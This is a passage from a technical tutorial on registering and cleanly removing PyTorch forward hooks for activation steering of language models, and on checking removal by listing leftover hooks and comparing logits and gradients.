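with hooked((block.register_forward_hook, steer_by_2)):
    during = block(x)

after = block(x)
print(list_hooks(block) - hooks_before)    # set()
print(torch.equal(before, after))          # True
print(torch.equal(before, during))         # False
```

The last line matters for an editing hook because if `before` and `during` were equal, the edit might never have run, and an unchanged output afterwards would not show that the hook had been removed.

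Subtracting the earlier list of hooks from the current one excludes hooks that other libraries had already installed. If the experiment was the first to request hidden states, transformers' recording hooks will appear as new entries, but the researcher should not remove them.

A language model can be checked by comparing its logits for a fixed prompt before registering hooks and after removing them, in evaluation mode and without a cache from an earlier run. Some GPU operations don't give exactly the same result every time, so it helps to run the prompt twice before registering any hooks. Any difference between those two runs gives a rough idea of the tolerance to allow.

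Listing the remaining hooks and comparing logits catch different problems. The list includes forgotten hooks that don't change the logits, such as one that only saves activations, or one that adds the same number to every entry of GPT-2's residual stream, which the later LayerNorms cancel. Comparing logits can reveal problems that the list can't, such as a weight that a hook has overwritten, a replaced `forward` method that is still there, or compiled code that still applies a removed hook. The logits should come from the same object that the next experiment will use, since a compiled model and the original can behave differently.

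Both parts of the check miss hooks on parameters. `parameter.register_hook(...)` stores a tensor hook in a dictionary on the parameter itself, and the hook lasts as long as the parameter does. It changes only gradients, so the logits stay the same. An experiment that uses these hooks should keep their handles in the same context manager as the others and also compare one gradient before and after.
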